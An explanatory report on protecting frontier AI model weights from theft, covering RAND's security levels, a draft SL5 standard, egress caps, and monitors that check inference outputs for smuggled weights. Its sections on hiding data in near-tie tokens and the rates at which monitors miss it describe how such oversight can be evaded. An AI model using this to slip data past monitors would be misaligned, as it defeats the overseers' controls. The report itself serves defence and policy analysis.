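The leading developers can probably protect their weights from most criminals, but not from a state that makes theft a priority. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Developers know how to protect weights better, but the strongest protection would take years to prepare and would slow their research.

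### What do SL1 to SL5 require?

RAND matched each security level to one of its five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, a second login step, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
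| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection against leaks through timing or emissions |

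RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A state agency may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so the defender has to assume that several layers will fail without warning.

RAND's experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but not on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

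### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft mainly considers a developer close to automating its own AI research, because a thief could use the stolen model to speed up a rival's research too. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

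In this design, the company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and running the model. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers elsewhere on the network send requests to the enclave and get results back through a connection whose hardware limits outgoing data.

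The physical rules resemble those for government rooms that hold secret intelligence. The rooms are shielded against radio emissions and normally have no windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Wireless devices are banned. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.

A company can't add most of this quickly, because it has to plan shielding before it builds and the chips need security features that take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to approach chipmakers while a new chip is still being designed. They want developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

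The draft covers training and internal use, but the network it describes has no publicly accessible parts, so a company that followed it could not sell direct access to its best model over the internet. In a talk a year earlier, Thiergart (*Security*, 2025) listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5. A company might keep its strongest model for internal use and sell a weaker one, but it would lose revenue.

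Each enclave must fit in one facility, and anything larger than the data limit has to travel between facilities on encrypted drives, so training one model across several sites may be infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that, without government help, a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's spies.

Hostile text can still enter an isolated network, because developers have to bring in training data and outside code. The draft requires them to hold this material in a separate area and screen it for poisoned data and jailbreaks. But Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem, which fits the record of prompt injection detectors.

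### Fewer people, two approvals and encrypted chips

Most developers will work below SL5 for some time, and several measures help at every level above the lowest. One is to reduce the number of people who can read the weight files. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Better software can make restricting access more practical by letting researchers do what they may need to do, such as send prompts to a model or start a training run, without letting them copy the file, which they rarely need to do.

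When Anthropic introduced its stronger "ASL-3" protections in 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. One blocks all programs that aren't on an approved list. Another requires two people to authorize access to model weights, so a thief has to recruit, deceive or hack two employees instead of one. The two-person rule works only if the second person checks the request carefully, and people who approve many requests tend to stop looking closely.

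On an ordinary server, an administrator or intruder with full control could read the model weights once they are decrypted for use. Confidential computing helps protect the weights while the model runs by decrypting them only inside a protected area of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. Before the chip receives the decryption key, it proves cryptographically which software it is running.

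RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in 2024. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial chips. The protected memory of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to get data out.

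### What does a cap on outgoing data achieve?

A cap on outgoing data is meant to work even after the other defences have failed. If a file has size S and data can leave at rate r, copying it out takes at least

t = S / r

If outgoing data is capped at 1 megabyte per second, copying out a 2-terabyte file takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. This holds for any method of attack, provided the attacker can't change the cap or carry a drive out of the building. SL4 and SL5 therefore call for limits in hardware, which an intruder can't switch off with a stolen password.

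The 23 days help only if someone notices the theft in that time. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" caps in 2025 and watches for unusual traffic so its systems can block a suspicious transfer. It hopes to lower the caps until stealing weights "before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who has already compromised much of its network.

A thief could steal the weights faster by compressing them first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work which found that a thief could probably compress weights to about one bit each, if he could retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. If the 2-terabyte file uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy would be 125 gigabytes and would take about 35 hours to transfer out. A cap on outgoing data of about 4 kilobytes per second would stretch that to a year.

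The cap also has to apply to all copies of the model combined. Suppose a company runs the model at ten sites, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte per second. A thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the compressed file from each and finish in three and a half hours.

### The traffic a company can't block

The cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers sent to customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. If 500 gigabytes a day were outgoing, the average rate would be almost 6 megabytes per second, well above the cap in the example.

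An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. At 500 gigabytes a day, the whole 2-terabyte file would fit into four days of answers, and the compressed version into six hours. These times are the worst case, because an answer that still reads normally can carry much less hidden data than its own size.

A company could compress answers before they leave its servers. Text compresses far more than weights do, so the company could set a lower cap on outgoing data without delaying customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also suggests keeping the strongest model behind a very tight limit, where it only answers short questions from a weaker model outside. The weaker model then writes the full reply. In the SL5 draft, an enclave could also reduce outgoing data by removing a model's hidden reasoning before sending the answer.

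*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could impose them without much inconvenience to legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to normal service. The right answer probably depends on the product, since a service that sends long videos must send far more data than one that sends text.

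### Checking answers against the model

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to find weights hidden in answers. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the server uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. In one common method, it picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ / T + gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, T is a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and gᵢ is a random number. The server calculates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer.

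A second server, which the intruder does not control, repeats the calculation and compares the tokens. To hide data, the intruder has to change some tokens, and each change may show up as a mismatch. The check takes less computation than producing the answer because the second server already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once.

Honest servers also produce some mismatches, because small rounding differences between machines can change which token wins when two have almost the same total. An intruder can try to hide data in these near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues measured how often they occur and calculated how much data an intruder could still get out. For one Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the intruder's capacity fell to less than 0.5% of the original, so stealing 1 terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as 1%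 in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a company that checks millions of answers.

A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested the 2025 method by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. False alarms were the main problem. On four open models, nearly every stream of honest answers set one off. The test also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine results over time, so a different rule might have worked better.

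Their own method collects weak evidence from many answers. Let Aⱼ be 1 if answer j contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. After J answers, the evidence is

M = (1 + λ₁(A₁ − q)) × … × (1 + λⱼ(Aⱼ − q)) × … × (1 + λ_J(A_J − q))

The number λⱼ sets how strongly answer j counts, and the system chooses it using only earlier answers. A suspicious mismatch raises M, and an answer without one lowers it. The alarm goes off when M reaches 200. If the server is honest, each factor averages at most 1, so M has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The system averages seven such calculations with different definitions of "suspicious", and the total chance of a false alarm, including the chance of a bad estimate of q, is at most 1%.

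This method caught every intruder who lacked the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder with the seed is harder to catch because he can see which tokens are near-ties and change only those. The monitor always caught him on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model when he hid about 0.026 bits per token, but on the 30-billion-weight model it never caught him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits.

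At 0.030 bits per token, stealing weights is slow. An intruder who controlled servers producing a million tokens per second would need just over a year to extract the 125-gigabyte copy and about 17 years to extract the full 2 terabytes. Monitoring more than 250 answers might also catch the intruder. But the same rate could leak a 256-bit encryption key in fewer than 10,000 tokens, so companies still have to protect small secrets in other ways.

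The guarantee holds only while customers' prompts, the model and the server software remain similar to those used to estimate q, so a company would have to re-estimate q after major changes. Both studies used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and both teams included Keri Warr of Anthropic. Neither paper says whether Anthropic uses the method on its own products.

### Where do the developers stand?

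Anthropic is the most explicit about the limits of its protection. Its August 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on weight security, which the security blog rud.is summarizes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic aims to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that use new chains of unknown software flaws. It says no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers.

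The appendix lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing data, two-person approval and hourly renewal of the most powerful logins. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and did not say which six. This keeps useful information from attackers but also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing sites with uneven security, and models are strengthening attackers faster than defences mature. Restrictions on suspicious customers and on distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company has since reduced standing access to systems that hold weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

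Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made different kinds of commitment. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, compared older versions of their policies. Google DeepMind recommended security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's abilities. It recommended SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Google DeepMind meant these levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did.

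In its framework, OpenAI set a "High" security standard and promised to define a "Critical" one later, but it didn't specify which attackers the High standard should stop. AI Lab Watch guessed that the described measures amounted to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, provided OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than that competitor. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception.

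Outside estimates of actual security are scarce. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most leading developers were just finishing SL2, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She noted that some weights were still on researchers' own machines. The December 2026 reviews suggest progress since then, but the two estimates may use different methods, and the newer one reached the public through unnamed sources. The press accounts also differ slightly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below level 3.

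### What does the law ask for?

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires developers to reach a particular RAND level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer. A theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" if it results in death or injury, so a developer would probably not have to report that an intelligence service had quietly copied its model.

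New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

European rules go further. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, and must report a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days. The code's suggested measures include limits on output rates. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

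A company can therefore satisfy the code without claiming that its security could stop state attackers. METR (2025) has written a sample framework for developers, based mainly on the code.

### Should powerful models wait for better security?

The strict view is that developers should not build very powerful models until SL4 or SL5 is ready. Developers already accept part of this view in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they commit to stronger weight security as models become more dangerous, and set conditions for halting development if their protections are insufficient.

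The main argument for much stronger security, as AI Lab Watch gives it, is that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer can't slow down to work on safety without being overtaken. It considers SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for such models. When it wrote, it did not think strong security was necessary yet, but it wanted companies to start preparing because even a rushed move to SL5 would probably take a couple of years.

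One argument against stronger protection is that work in an enclave would be slower, and a company that adopted SL5 alone would probably fall behind competitors that didn't. Thiergart thinks government-style secrecy, with each team knowing only its own part of the work, would reduce productivity too much to be workable. She also says that the industry depends on many foreign engineers and that US government clearance is too slow for it.

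Opponents can also argue that a rival would gain little from theft. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, and anyone can download them. Rivals can also distil closed models without a break-in. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies that distil American models on a large scale develop their own much faster and at lower cost.

These points weaken the case for guarding an ordinary model regardless of cost, but they don't settle the question for the strongest models. A few months' lead could matter a lot if models are speeding up research or finding unpatched software flaws. Distillation may also become harder. According to rud.is, Anthropic trained test models on transcripts from its products and found that its countermeasures clearly reduced what the models learned about coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology, but it said the countermeasures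 were "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Thiergart also argues that stronger security would be useful even if rivals will catch up anyway. A rival with an equally good model has little reason to steal weights but more reason to sabotage, for instance by corrupting training data or damaging a training run. Much of the protection for weights would also help against sabotage, though caps on outgoing data would not.

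A simple comparison shows which facts matter. Suppose theft would wipe out a lead of g months, stronger security would lower the chance of theft by p, and that security would delay the developer by d months. If only the lead counts, the security is worth having when

p × g > d

If a developer has a six-month lead and stronger protection cuts the chance of theft by 50 percentage points, that protection is worth a delay of up to three months. If open-weight models were only two months behind, it would be worth a delay of up to one month. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with an unguarded model, such as attacking hospitals or power grids, which may be the stronger reason to protect it.

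The lead that matters is in dangerous abilities, which general benchmarks may measure badly. Evaluators could test each new open-weight model on hacking and AI research to see how quickly such models are catching up. Nobody has published a measurement of how much enclave rules slow work, but a developer could have one team follow them for a few months and compare its output with that of similar teams. It is hardest to estimate how much stronger protection would reduce the chance of theft, because states hide their successes. Government hacking teams could attack a company's defences with its permission, which would give better evidence than a checklist.

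The delay would also matter less if all leading developers accepted it together, since none would fall behind the others. They would need some way to check compliance. AI Lab Watch points out that a company currently can't prove its security level to competitors, so each may suspect the others of skimping on security.

Preparing for SL5 is much less burdensome than working under it. A company can choose suitable buildings and ask for better chips now, then decide later whether to accept the slower research that SL5 would bring. Construction and chip design take a long time, so this preparation seems worthwhile even for a company that doubts it will ever need SL5.
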